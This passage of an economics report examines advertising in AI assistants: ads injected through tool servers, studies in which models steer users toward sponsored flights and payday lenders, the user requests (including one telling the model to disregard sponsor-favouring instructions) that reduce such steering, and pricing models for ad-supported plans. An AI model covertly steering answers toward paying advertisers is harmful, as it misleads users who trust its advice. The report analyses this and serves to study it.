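Some ads already reach models through their tools. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for them in November 2026 on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for assistants to call outside tools. Of 101,363 open server addresses, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of these returned ads during the tests. The true number is probably higher, because the team couldn't test servers that require a login.

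On about half of those 226 servers, the tool's operator had inserted the ads itself. Most were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys something. Many of these links may be attached to results the tool would have returned anyway, so they needn't make the answer worse. But a query that signalled an intention to buy often brought back different ads from a general query on the same subject.

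Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destinations. Users see a label only if the model includes it in its answer, and Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test whether models do. They propose attaching a standard label to each paid item, so that the user's app can display it whatever the model writes. This would also help people on ad-free plans, since their assistants may call the same tools.

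### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues tried four short requests that a customer could add to the flight question. This table gives the share of trials in which models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
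| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked extremely well, and the result barely depended on the judge. The table may have contributed little, though, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked almost as well without a table, and nobody tested a table without that rule.

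The rule works better for two similar flights than for mattresses. Someone with a bad back doesn't want the cheapest mattress and may not know which features to compare. A table also can't include a rival product that the assistant's search tool left out.

Maier and colleagues treat harmful products as an exception. In their version of the payday-loan task, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Their program counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, even in a warning. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate. They didn't test the added requests on this task, but they argue that such requests wouldn't help because a person in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, which seems right for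 someone who needs insulin today.

### Who gets the protection?

A user has to suspect steering before she thinks of asking for a table, and most of Salvi's participants noticed no bias. She also has to know what to ask for. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found large differences in "machine fluency", people's ability to instruct an AI agent so that it does what they want, and warns that these could become a new source of economic inequality.

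Maier and colleagues suggest that schools teach students to make such requests, and they expect price-comparison sites to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. In an ordinary shop, careful customers protect careless ones because everyone pays the same price, and a shop that charges too much loses the customers who check. But an assistant answers each person separately, and a request for a comparison table reveals which customers are careful. A provider could recommend the $500 flight to them and keep recommending the $1,500 one to everyone else.

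The provider could instead include the comparison in every answer, which would protect people who have never heard of steering. But a provider that earns money from sponsored recommendations has little reason to do that unless steering loses it more revenue from users who leave than it brings in from sponsors.

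## Which plans and prices would a profit-seeking provider choose?

Suppose a provider sells a premium plan and a basic plan to two kinds of user. A keen user values premium at $30 a month and basic at $12. A casual user values either plan at $5. The provider can't tell them apart. The example ignores computing costs.

If basic costs $5, the most a casual user will pay, a keen user can buy it and come out $7 ahead. She will choose premium only if it leaves her at least as well off, so the provider can charge at most $23 for it. Her $7 is an information rent, like the lawyer's surplus in the earlier example. If the provider could recognise a keen user, it would charge her $30 for premium. The more she values basic, the larger her rent and the less the provider can charge for premium, even though she never buys basic.

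Now the provider puts ads in the basic plan, which cuts its value to $8 for the keen user and $4 for the casual one. Basic sells for $4, so a keen user who switched to it would gain only $4, and the provider can raise the price of premium to $26. Premium still has no ads, and only its price has changed.

If there are two casual users for each keen one, the three together pay $33 before the provider introduces ads and $34 afterwards. The provider would therefore gain from running ads even if it gave the ad space to advertisers for free.

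With only one casual user for each keen one, ads lower the price of premium. Without ads, the two plans would bring in $28, so the provider sells only premium, for $30, and the casual user gets nothing. With ads, the two plans bring in $30 plus what advertisers pay, so the provider offers both. The casual user gets an assistant, and the keen user pays $26 instead of $30. So ads raise the price of premium if the provider would have offered a basic plan anyway, and lower it if the basic plan exists only because of the ads.

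### From two users to a full menu

Ji and colleagues worked out the most profitable menu of plans for a single provider. Each user has a type θ between 0 and 1, which measures how much she values good answers. In their main version, the types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The provider doesn't know any user's type. It designs a plan for each type, with a quality q, an ad load α between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum), and a price T. Quality covers the model's capability, its reasoning effort and the usage limit.

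A user's surplus from her plan is

θq(1 − δα) − T

A plan with quality q and ad load α has effective quality q(1 − δα), where δ is the share of quality lost at a full ad load (α = 1). If δ is 0.6, a plan of quality 0.5 with a full ad load is as useful as an ad-free plan of quality 0.2.

The provider collects the price and also earns ad revenue of

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The λ term is income that grows with answer quality, because a more capable assistant can better infer what the user wants and match ads to it. The r term is income from simply showing ads, and each extra ad adds less than the one before. Providing quality q costs q²/2, so doubling quality quadruples the computing cost.

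Suppose the provider makes the plan for type θ slightly better. For each unit of effective quality, it can charge her θ more. But the better plan also tempts everyone keener than she is, a share 1 − θ of all users, and the provider has to cut their prices to keep them on their own plans. Its net gain per unit is

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

Economists call this the virtual value. It is 0.8 for a user of type 0.9 and −0.2 for a user of type 0.4. The type 0.4 user would pay for an assistant, but serving her would lose the provider more on its expensive plans than she would pay. Without ads, the provider earns the most by giving each user of type θ a quality of 2θ − 1 if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so half the users get no service.

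Ads bring in money from people the provider would otherwise turn away. For users with a negative virtual value, even the damage that ads do is profitable, because it makes their plan less tempting to keener users, so they get the full ad load. For users keener than these, the damage costs the provider more in lost fees than it saves, so they see fewer ads, and the keenest see none. As long as λ + r is less than δ, the menu has up to four parts.

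| User's type | Plan |
|---|---|
| Up to ½ − λ/(2(1 − δ)) | Free, with a full ad load, but too weak to be of any use |
| From there to ½ + λ/(2δ) | Useful and cheap, with a full ad load |
| From there to (2δ + λ + √(λ² + 4δr))/(4δ) | Better and dearer, with fewer ads |
| Above that | Ad-free, with the same quality as if there were no advertising |

If λ + r is greater than δ, ads are so profitable that even the keenest user sees some.

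### One menu in numbers

Ji and colleagues plot the case where δ is 0.6, λ is 0.2 and r is 0.15. The figures here for that case and its variations are this report's own calculations from their formulas. Prices are scaled so that 1 is the most the keenest user would pay for the best ad-free service.

The menu has four parts, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.67 and 0.85. A quarter of users get a useless free plan, about 42% get a useful plan with a full ad load, 18% see some ads and 15% see none.

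| User's type | Menu | Quality | Ad load | Effective quality | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Subscriptions only | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | With ads | 0.12 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | Subscriptions only | 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | With ads | 0.43 | 71% | 0.24 | 0.141 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | Subscriptions only | 0.80 | None | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.160 |
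| 0.9 | With ads | 0.80 | None | 0.80 | 0.598 | 0.123 |

The user at 0.4 gets an assistant she wouldn't otherwise have had, though a poor one. Her virtual value is negative, but better answers to her questions now bring in enough ad revenue to make her worth serving.

The user at 0.75 loses the most quality. Her plan's quality drops from 0.50 to 0.43 even before counting the harm from ads, because she will pay less for quality that ads partly spoil, and the extra ad income doesn't make up for that. Once that harm is counted, she gets less than half the useful service she had. Her price also drops by more than half, but her surplus still falls by about a third.

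The user at 0.9 pays 7% more for the same service because her fallback plans have got worse, as they did for the keen user in the dollar example. Every ad-free user pays the same extra amount, 0.0375, which in this case is a quarter of r. If showing ads becomes more lucrative and nothing else changes, users who stay on ad-free plans pay more, users who stay on partly advertised plans pay less for a worse service, and prices on fully advertised plans don't change.

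### Why the total can rise while users lose

Total consumer surplus falls 17%, from 0.042 under pure subscription to 0.035 with ads, while the provider's profit rises from 0.083 to 0.144. Ji and colleagues define social welfare as consumer surplus plus profit, so it rises from 0.125 to 0.179. They prove that social welfare rises wherever all the conditions for an ad-free plan hold, even when total consumer surplus falls.

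The higher price of ad-free plans doesn't change the sum of user welfare and provider profit, because the provider gains what ad-free users lose. The sum rises because ad revenue and the service that new users receive together outweigh the damage to the middle plans.

The increase is not clearly an improvement. About a third of it is ad revenue from the quarter of users who get no value from their free plan. The sum also counts each dollar from advertisers as a gain, regardless of what they get for it. If a mattress company pays for an ad that only takes a sale from an equally good rival, the provider gains the price of the ad, but the advertisers together lose the same amount.

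Ads don't always reduce consumer surplus in this model. If λ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, consumer surplus is 0.056, a third higher than with no ads. If λ stays at 0.2 and r is only 0.01, it is about 4% higher than with no ads. Users do better when ad income depends on good answers than when ads pay the same whatever the answer. But in both examples, everyone on a partly advertised or ad-free plan is worse off than with no ads, and all the gains go to users on the fully ad-supported plan.

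Ji and colleagues didn't estimate λ, r or δ from data, so we can't use their model to determine whether ChatGPT's users as a group have gained or lost. OpenAI's use of bidding per click may raise λ, since people are more likely to click an ad that fits their request. The missing estimates also matter for regulation, because in this model a moderate cap on ads leaves users better off than either a ban or no limit only for some values of λ, r and δ.

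### When computing gets cheaper

In the model, cheaper computing reduces ads for some users but leaves them in place for most, even though ads pay for computing.

For example, if the cost of quality in the worked case is halved, the user at 0.4 gets twice the quality with the same full ad load. For the user at 0.75, quality rises from 0.43 to 0.92 and the ad load falls from 71% to 38%. For the user at 0.8, the ad load falls from 43% to zero. The share of users on ad-free plans rises from 15% to 22%.

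Ads decrease in the middle of the menu because they reduce a plan's quality by a fraction. Better plans therefore lose more quality to ads, while the income from showing ads stays the same. No user is worse off than before the cost reduction, and the provider earns more.

But the boundaries at 0.25 and 0.67 don't move, however cheap computing becomes. The bottom quarter of users still gets nothing useful, and everyone else below 0.67 still gets a full ad load. The provider still won't offer these users a better plan, because improving the cheap plan would force down the price of the expensive ones.

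Ad revenue also rises in this example, by about 13%, even though no user sees more ads and some see fewer. The fully advertised users now get better answers, so each of their ads is worth more. The 13% figure assumes that ad income grows in proportion to quality. When Ji and colleagues instead assumed that quality adds less and less to ad income, halving the cost raised ad revenue by 3.6%.

In August 2026, OpenAI removed the cap on free text chats, which gave free users more service, but kept the ads. This resembles the pattern for the lowest plan on the menu, though it could equally have been a response to competitors.

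If ad income depended very strongly on quality, separate plans could disappear. In another version of the model, there are three groups of users and a cap on quality. As λ rises, the provider first gives the lowest group a useful plan and later offers everyone the best service with a full ad load. Nobody would pay for a plan identical to a free one, so there would be a single free plan. For this to happen, the provider must earn more from advertisers for each unit of quality than even the keenest user would pay for it. That seems far from the position of a company that still gets most of its revenue from sources other than ads.

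### Would a provider make ads worse on purpose?

In older theories of ad-funded media, a broadcaster had little reason to annoy people, because a station that showed too many ads would lose viewers. Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate's 2005 model of broadcasting belongs to a line of work that, according to Ji and colleagues, emphasises this trade-off between ad nuisance and audience size. In *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets*, a 2015 survey of this work, Anderson and Bruno Jullien explain that media tend to be free when advertisers value people's attention and ads don't bother people much.

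A paid ad-free version changes this, because an annoyed viewer can now upgrade instead of leaving. *Paying to Remove Advertisements* (Tåg, 2009) models a monopolist that adds a paid ad-free option to an ad-funded product. In the model, the monopolist shows more ads on the free version to make paying more attractive. The monopolist and advertisers gain and consumers lose, and their combined welfare can rise or fall. The firm can even show more ads when ads become more annoying, because each one then gives people a stronger reason to upgrade.

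Consumers can lose when a company adds a paid plan to a service funded only by ads, as in Tåg's comparison, and when it adds ads to a subscription-only service, as in Ji's. In both cases, the company can then charge people to escape something it controls.

Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, studied which ads such a company would pick. Each ad brings in revenue R and has a level of annoyance d, which costs a user of type θ an amount θd. If types spread evenly, showing the ad to that user is worth this much to the provider:

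R − θd + (1 − θ)d

When the provider shows a user an ad, it receives R but has to lower her price by θd. The ad also makes her plan less attractive to keener users, so the provider can charge them more, which is worth (1 − θ)d to it. For every user except the keenest, the provider therefore gains more from the ad than R − θd, the ad's net value to the provider and the user together. This gives it a reason to show some ads that harm the user by more than the revenue they bring in.

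Suppose the provider can show a user of type 0.4 either of two ads that each earn 0.1. One doesn't annoy anybody and the other has an annoyance of 1. The harmless ad is worth 0.1 to the provider, while the annoying one is worth 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.3, even though it lowers the user's welfare by 0.4. Among ads that earn the same, the provider shows the most annoying ones to users with negative virtual values and the least annoying ones to everyone else.

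This is a theoretical prediction, and Ichihashi and colleagues had streaming services, social media and newspapers in mind. ChatGPT's small, labelled ad boxes don't look designed to annoy free users. But the same reasoning applies to anything that makes a cheap plan worse, including slow replies and tight limits. A provider can use those without angering advertisers.

Ichihashi and colleagues also found that more profitable ads can weaken a company's incentive to invest in quality. When ads pay better, the company gives more content to people with low valuations. Improving that content makes the cheap plans more tempting to keen users, so quality becomes more expensive to provide. In Ji's model, by contrast, ad income can raise quality for users with the lowest valuations, because better answers make their ads worth more. A higher r has no such link to quality and never raises it for these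 users.

An AI company trains a model that many plans share, as Ichihashi assumes, and then sets usage limits and reasoning effort for each plan, as Ji assumes. Advertising could therefore fund higher usage limits on free plans while slightly reducing the return on training a better model, although competition between AI companies probably affects training much more.

### How many plans are worth having?

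In Ji's model, every type above the bottom group has its own plan, but real providers sell only a handful of plans. Gutt, Mehta and Quinn's *Hit the GAS* (2026) suggests that this may cost them little profit. The researchers asked 316 people how much they would pay for an invented video service and how long they would watch it with zero to four ads an hour. Each additional hourly ad cut viewing by about 19% of its ad-free level. Gutt and colleagues then calculated the most profitable version of each of four menus, assuming advertisers pay $30 per thousand ads shown.

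| Menu | Free plan | Monthly price without ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ads only | 2.64 ads an hour | Not available |
| Subscription only | None | $11.69 |
| One free plan and one ad-free plan | 3.79 ads an hour | $12.39 |
| Sliding scale of ads and prices | 4 ads an hour | $12.49 |

The sliding scale earned 20% more per user than subscription alone and 148% more than ads alone, but only 1.8% more than the simple pair of plans.

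With these numbers, adding a paid plan to the ad-funded service raises the free plan's ad load by 44%, as we would expect from Tåg's argument. Adding a free plan with ads to the subscription service raises the price of the unchanged ad-free plan by 70 cents, or 6%, as in Ji's model. This second change gives people who couldn't afford the subscription a free plan but leaves the keenest viewers worse off.

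The menus with a paid plan gave users as a group about equal consumer surplus, roughly 45% more than ads alone. So at least in this case, the extra profit from combining ads and subscriptions didn't come mainly at users' expense.

This is the closest any of these models comes to real prices, but the service it studies is very different from a chatbot. Showing a film once more costs almost nothing, and the ads don't change the film. The respondents also knew the service didn't exist, and they may have misjudged how much they would watch.

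### The light user who hates ads

In Ji's model, the people who care most about good answers also lose the most from ads. Among real users, the two don't always go together. Someone who asks two questions a week may detest ads, while a heavy user may hardly notice them.

DeValve and Pekeč's *Optimal Price/Advertising Menus for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (2022) models users who differ in how much they dislike ads, which the company can't observe. The company's best menu then moves toward the familiar choice between a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them. When users differ in more than one way, exact answers are very hard to find. Paramahamsa (2026) found that, depending on the conditions, the seller may show ads to nobody, only to the people who tolerate them, or to everyone. Gutt and colleagues could only bound how much revenue a simple menu would lose, and Ji and colleagues leave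 the case of multiple differences open.

ChatGPT's free users can turn off ads by accepting fewer messages and tools, which amounts to a low-quality, ad-free plan at no charge. This plan shouldn't exist if people differed only in how keen they are on the service, because only high-quality plans are ad-free in Ji's optimal menu. OpenAI may have noticed that some light users dislike ads enough to leave, or it may have wanted to reassure people and regulators at little cost.

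The ordinary Free plan doesn't quite fit the model either, because the model's only free plan is useless and every user who benefits from a plan pays at least a little. In practice, charging 30 cents a month would probably cost a provider more in card fees and lost sign-ups than it brought in.

### What survives other changes

Ji and colleagues also changed several other assumptions, mostly one at a time.

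| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Ads also cause some irritation that doesn't depend on quality | The four-part menu survives if the irritation is limited. The lowest group needs some quality just to offset it |
| Ads help users find things | Users end up as if λ were higher, and the provider adds the value of that help to the price |
| Keen users are worth more to advertisers | Some low types still gain and users on partly advertised and ad-free plans lose, within limits on how much more |
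| Better answers raise ad income by less and less | The main results hold if the slowdown is slight |
| Keen users are more likely to be sensitive to ads | The results hold for each level of sensitivity separately, but nobody has solved the combined menu |

In the model, useful ads do not remove the conflict between the provider and its users. When ads help a user, the provider charges her for that help through a higher subscription price. She benefits only indirectly, because the provider has more reason to improve the plans that carry ads.

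Competition should limit how much the provider can charge. In the dollar example, if a rival offered an equally good basic plan without ads for $5, the keen user could get her $7 of surplus there, so the provider would have to keep premium at $23. Anthropic's Claude is already a rival without ads, though its plans aren't identical to ChatGPT's.

Ji and colleagues represent competition by making the provider put some weight on consumer surplus. Users on ad-free and partly advertised plans are still worse off than they would be with a subscription-only provider under the same competitive pressure. In the worked case, all the useful fully advertised plans leave their users better off only if the provider weights consumer surplus at most half as much as its own profit. Above that weight, some of those users are worse off too, because a subscription-only provider under the same pressure would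 have served them fairly well.

Gutt and colleagues model a rival as an alternative available to every user. Subscription prices fall, and users who value the service least may leave for the rival. Neither version has two companies reacting to each other's prices and ads, so neither can predict what would happen if Anthropic cut its prices in response to ads in ChatGPT.

### If users can't see the damage

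All these models assume that people know what they are getting. That is reasonable for an ad that interrupts a film, but much less so for a steered answer, because most people in Salvi's book experiment didn't notice any bias.

Suppose a full ad load actually destroys 60% of an answer's usefulness, but users think it destroys 30%. The provider sets its plans and prices according to users' beliefs, because those determine what they will pay. With λ at 0.2 and r at 0.15, ad income is now large enough, compared with the damage users perceive, that the provider drops the ad-free plan and shows ads to everyone.

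The users at 0.4, 0.75 and 0.9 would all pay more for their plans than the plans were worth to them. The user at 0.75, for instance, would pay 0.213 for a service worth 0.165 because she believed it was worth 0.289. She would be better off without the assistant, but economists who inferred her surplus from her choice would conclude that it was positive.

Damage that users can see gives the provider a reason to offer an ad-free plan, because users become more willing to pay for one, but hidden damage does not. This calculation assumes that users never learn about hidden damage, but some would presumably become disappointed over time and leave.

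The models also assume that the provider sticks to the menu it announces. If it could quietly add more ads after people had subscribed, users might expect this and pay less from the start. Ji and colleagues don't say whether users would be better or worse off.

### Better or worse than what?

Ji and colleagues find that ad-free subscribers are worse off, but this result depends on comparing them with the customers of a provider whose only revenue is subscriptions. They point out that such a provider might not survive, because it would also have to pay the fixed cost of data centres and other infrastructure, which their model leaves out.

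In the worked case, a provider earns 0.083 from subscriptions alone and 0.144 from subscriptions and ads together. If its fixed costs were 0.1, it could stay in business only with ads. The user at 0.9 would then be better off with ads, because she would get a surplus of 0.123, whereas without ads she would have no service and no surplus.

This defence looks fairly weak for OpenAI so far. Ads still bring in only a small part of its revenue, so it is hard to argue that ChatGPT Plus exists only because of the ads on the Free plan.

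The benefit to free users is also less certain than in the model, where a provider without ads gives the lower half of its users nothing. ChatGPT had a free plan without ads until February 2026, so free users may only have lost by the change, unless OpenAI needed the ads to keep offering a free plan or to lift the cap on text chats. We can't tell without knowing what a free user costs to serve, which OpenAI hasn't published in any of its announcements about ads.

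## Does the risk of losing users keep ads in check?

In Ji's model, each user picks a plan once, but real users can leave at any time. A provider that drives a user away loses revenue from the ads she would have seen later and any subscription she might have bought, which gives it a reason to limit ads.

Suppose an ad next to the mattress buyer's answer would earn the provider 1.6 cents, and keeping her as a user is worth $20 in future profit. If the ad lowers the chance that she stays by 0.1 percentage points, it costs the provider 2 cents on average, so the provider leaves it out. If she barely notices the harm and the chance that she stays falls by only 0.01 percentage points, the ad costs 0.2 cents and the provider shows it.

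Harm to the user enters this calculation only if it makes her leave. A paid recommendation that adds $200 to the price of her mattress is still profitable if she never finds out, while a garish banner can lose money by driving her away, even though it does her almost no harm. The fear of losing users therefore restrains harms that users notice and blame on the assistant, but it does little about steered answers, which most of Salvi's participants failed to notice.

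The strength of this check also depends on how much a user is worth to the provider. ChatGPT's ads were bringing in about a dollar per user per year in August, so a free user would be worth $20 mainly because she might subscribe. A 5% chance that she pays $20 a month for 20 months would be enough, before costs. Someone who could never afford a subscription might be worth only $2, in which case even the more annoying ad costs the provider just 0.2 cents. The risk of losing users therefore protects likely subscribers more than people with little money. And if a free user costs more to serve than she will ever bring in, the provider gains when she leaves.

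### Deciding one question at a time

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides, for each question from a free user, whether to show an ad with the answer. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival assistant. Each ad-free answer she reads adds to her good experience of the service, which makes her more likely to come back, while each one with an ad adds to her ad exposure, which makes her less likely to. She subscribes once her good experience passes a threshold, and from then on pays every period and sees no ads.

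The provider shows the ad if

R × P + β(W₁ − W₀) ≥ 0

Here R is what the ad earns if she reads the answer, and P is the probability that she does. W₁ is the provider's expected future profit from her if it shows the ad, and W₀ is the same profit if it doesn't. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the provider puts on the next period compared with this one. In the mattress example, the first term is 1.6 cents and the second is either −2 or −0.2 cents. The cost of computing the answer cancels out because the provider pays it either way.

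The rule favours ads on questions that advertisers pay well for. It favours ad-free answers for users who are sensitive to ads, and on questions where a good answer does most to win the user over. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a cutoff for each of these factors by assuming that the advantage of an ad-free answer rises or falls steadily with it. The cutoffs are reasonable, but they don't show how users behave.

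The subscription price matters most for a user who is one good answer away from subscribing. An ad would delay her first payment, and a higher price makes that delay cost the provider more, so the provider has more reason to give her an ad-free answer. A higher price also makes users who are further from subscribing harder to convert, so for them it could either strengthen or weaken the provider's incentive to leave out ads.

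### A simulated market

Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 users over 20 periods, with β at 0.95, under four policies. The provider could follow the most profitable rule, look only one period ahead, show ads with every answer, or never show ads. Showing ads with every answer brought in money early, but more users left and fewer subscribed.

They then ran the four policies on 300 users under eight market conditions, five times each. The table gives the provider's average total profit, in the simulation's own units, and two results for the most profitable rule.

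| Market condition | Best rule | One period ahead | Always ads | Never ads | Ad-free share under best rule | Subscribers under best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users sensitive to ads | 9.19 | 6.66 | 1.40 | 8.42 | 92% | 260 |
| Users tolerant of ads | 3.65 | 1.85 | 1.41 | 2.27 | 87% | 217 |
| High ad income | 3.85 | 3.11 | 1.83 | 2.34 | 87% | 130 |
| Low ad income | 7.22 | 5.03 | 0.82 | 7.04 | 92% | 285 |
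| Expensive computing | 5.13 | 3.07 | 1.36 | 3.62 | 64% | 196 |
| Cheap computing | 8.16 | 6.03 | 1.36 | 7.30 | 93% | 243 |
| Strong rivals | 5.20 | 3.77 | 1.34 | 4.16 | 84% | 196 |
| Weak rivals | 6.03 | 4.10 | 1.35 | 4.97 | 86% | 223 |

In the simulation, always showing ads was the worst policy under every condition, and the best rule kept most answers to free users ad-free. This is weak evidence that users would see few ads in a real market, because between 43% and 95% of the simulated users subscribed under the best rule and no subscriber ever cancelled. Under those conditions, almost any ad that delays a subscription loses the provider more money than it earns. A provider whose free users rarely upgrade would show many more ads.

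Some of the other patterns come from how Zhang and colleagues set up the simulation. In their theory, an answer costs the same to compute with or without an ad, but in the simulation only ad-free answers cost anything to compute. This probably explains why expensive computing cuts the ad-free share to 64%.

They also report that the provider earns more when ad income is low, which they attribute to it giving up less by leaving ads out. That can't be the whole reason, because a provider that never shows ads has no ad income to give up, yet its profit is also three times as high when ad income is low. The difference must arise because, in the simulation, a question's value to advertisers also affects how likely users are to read an ad-free answer to it.

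### Ads that sell the subscription

In this model, an ad can drive a user away, but it can also push her into the paid plan, because ad exposure lowers the amount of good experience she needs before she subscribes.

Suppose the ad that the provider left out, which would have cost it 2 cents, also makes the mattress buyer 0.01 percentage points more likely to subscribe. If a subscriber is worth $100 more than a free user, this adds 1 cent to what the ad brings in. The total is now 2.6 cents, more than the ad costs, so the provider shows it. Her annoyance, which would have kept the provider from showing the ad, is now part of the reason to show it, much as a worse cheap plan helps sell the expensive one in Ji's menu.

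Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about this effect, because an appendix that replaces the threshold with a probability of subscribing assumes that ad exposure makes people less likely to subscribe. Either assumption is plausible, since someone who dislikes a free service may pay to improve it or may decide it isn't worth having. Evidence from Pandora, an American internet radio service, supports the assumption that ads make people more likely to subscribe.

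### When is the profitable choice also the best one?

Zhang and colleagues compare the provider's rule with one that maximises a form of social welfare, the provider's profit plus the benefit to users. Advertisers don't count. They prove that the two rules make the same choice whenever the provider's gain or loss from showing an ad is larger than

2U + (2β/(1 − β)) × max(U, D)

U is the most that a single answer can help or harm a free user. D is the largest possible difference, in one period, between the provider's profit from a subscriber and the combined benefit to the provider and the subscriber. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules can give different results only when the provider is nearly indifferent about showing the ad.

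The range that counts as "close" is wide. With β at 0.95, as in the paper's simulation, 2β/(1 − β) is 38, so the bound is at least 40 times U. If an answer can be worth up to 10 cents to a user, the theorem guarantees that the provider's choice is also the best one only when the provider gains or loses more than $4 from a single ad. In the mattress example, the provider loses 0.4 cents from the ad it leaves out and gains 1.4 cents from the one it shows. The two rules may still agree on ads like these, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

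### What Pandora's listeners did

Pandora ran the largest experiment on ad load between June 2014 and April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned about 1.8 million of them to each of nine groups and kept about 18 million on its usual schedule. The nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Listeners stayed in the same group for all 21 months. Pandora couldn't always find an ad to fill a slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

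The group with the most ads heard 84% more of them per hour than the group with the fewest. In the final month, it listened 4.5% less. Across all the groups, one extra ad an hour had these effects:

| Outcome at the end of the experiment | Effect of one extra ad an hour |
|---|---|
| Hours of listening | 2.1% lower |
| Days with any listening | 1.9% lower |
| Share of listeners who had left | 0.34 percentage points higher |
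| Share of listeners with a paid subscription | 0.14 to 0.15 percentage points higher |

One extra ad an hour raised the usual load by about 28%. Even with 2% fewer listening hours, Pandora would play about 25% more ads in total. If advertisers paid the same for each ad, the extra income would far outweigh the income lost from reduced listening. They might well pay less, since Pandora already had trouble filling its ad slots. Goli and colleagues' agreement with the company kept them from publishing a full account of costs and benefits.

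When Pandora played more ads, more than two listeners left for each one who subscribed. A subscription cost $4.99 a month, so the new subscriptions alone would make up for the departures unless a departing listener had been worth more than about $2 a month to Pandora. Pandora could therefore have profited from making its free service worse even if the extra ads earned nothing. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond to more ads by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

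Only about 1% of the listeners in the experiment were subscribers when it began, a long way from the rates in Zhang's simulation. (The experiment left out subscribers who never used the free service, so Pandora's overall rate was higher.)

Listening also took 12 to 15 months to level off, and after a month or two it had fallen by only about a third of the eventual decline. Two of the researchers worked on a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (2024) reports that listening again took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. A company that judged a higher ad load after six months would therefore see nearly all the new subscribers but only some of the lost listening, and would probably show more ads than was in its own interest.

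An AI provider could also miss most of the lost usage if it checked only whether ads made conversations shorter. About four fifths of the lost listening came from people returning on fewer days or not at all, and the rest from shorter listening on the days they did return.

### Do the results apply to an assistant?

People can skip past a labelled box under a chatbot's answer, but not a radio ad that interrupts the music, so labelled boxes may drive away even fewer people than radio ads do. A field experiment on Facebook also suggests that ads drive away few users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 users install a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the platform. Replacing personalised ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced both clicks and long-run use, which suggests that people got some value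 from the relevant ads.

Not every study finds such patient users. Goli and colleagues cite Kenneth Wilbur's 2008 estimate that cutting ad time by 10% could raise an American television channel's audience by 25%. But Wilbur didn't have a randomised experiment, and when Goli's team applied similar non-experimental methods to Pandora's data, the results greatly overstated the effect of ads. Goli's team also cites an experiment with annoying display ads, which in plausible cases cost a website more than they earned. A provider would have good reason to avoid ads like those.

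An assistant also differs from a radio station because people act on its answers. If users came to believe that OpenAI was letting advertisers pay to influence those answers, they might leave in much larger numbers than Pandora's listeners did. We can't estimate how likely that is from the Pandora or Facebook experiments, because songs and friends' photos don't become less useful when an ad appears next to them.

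### When people stop clicking

Google had a more immediate reason to limit its ads than the risk of losing users. People who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness".

Measuring this is difficult because a change to the ads alters clicks at once, even if users' habits haven't changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two solutions. In the first, one group of users sees the changed ads, usually for about three months, while another sees the normal ones. Then both groups see identical ads, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. In the second, Google tracks how the habit forms by showing the changed ads to a new random set of people each day and comparing them with people who have been seeing those ads all along.

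*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that users clicked ads more readily if earlier ads had been relevant and had led to good web pages, and less readily if they hadn't. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

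This is the best example of a company finding that it earned more with fewer ads. OpenAI has a similar incentive, since most campaigns on ChatGPT use bidding tied to clicks or purchases, and users who ignore the ads bring in less money. But the experiments measured how willing people were to click, and the risk of losing that willingness restrains a provider only when users can recognise an ad. If the mattress buyer takes a paid recommendation for ordinary advice and the mattress turns out to be bad, she won't learn to ignore ads.

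A company can also respond to ads blindness by making its ads harder to recognise. ADM+S Centre's *A US judge just called Google the ‘highest quality search engine’* compares screenshots of Google's results for the word "hotel". In 2013, the ads sat in a coloured box and a separate column. By 2016, the column had gone and the top ads looked more like ordinary results. In 2024, sponsored links took up much of the screen before the main results. The comparison covers only one search term, and the earlier cut was on phones, but it suggests that Google's restraint was limited.

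### Does competition help?

The threat of leaving is weak if users have nowhere better to go. In 2024, a US court found that Google had monopoly power in general search, partly because of an internal Google study. According to the *Client Alert*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Jenner & Block, the study found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changed its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere.

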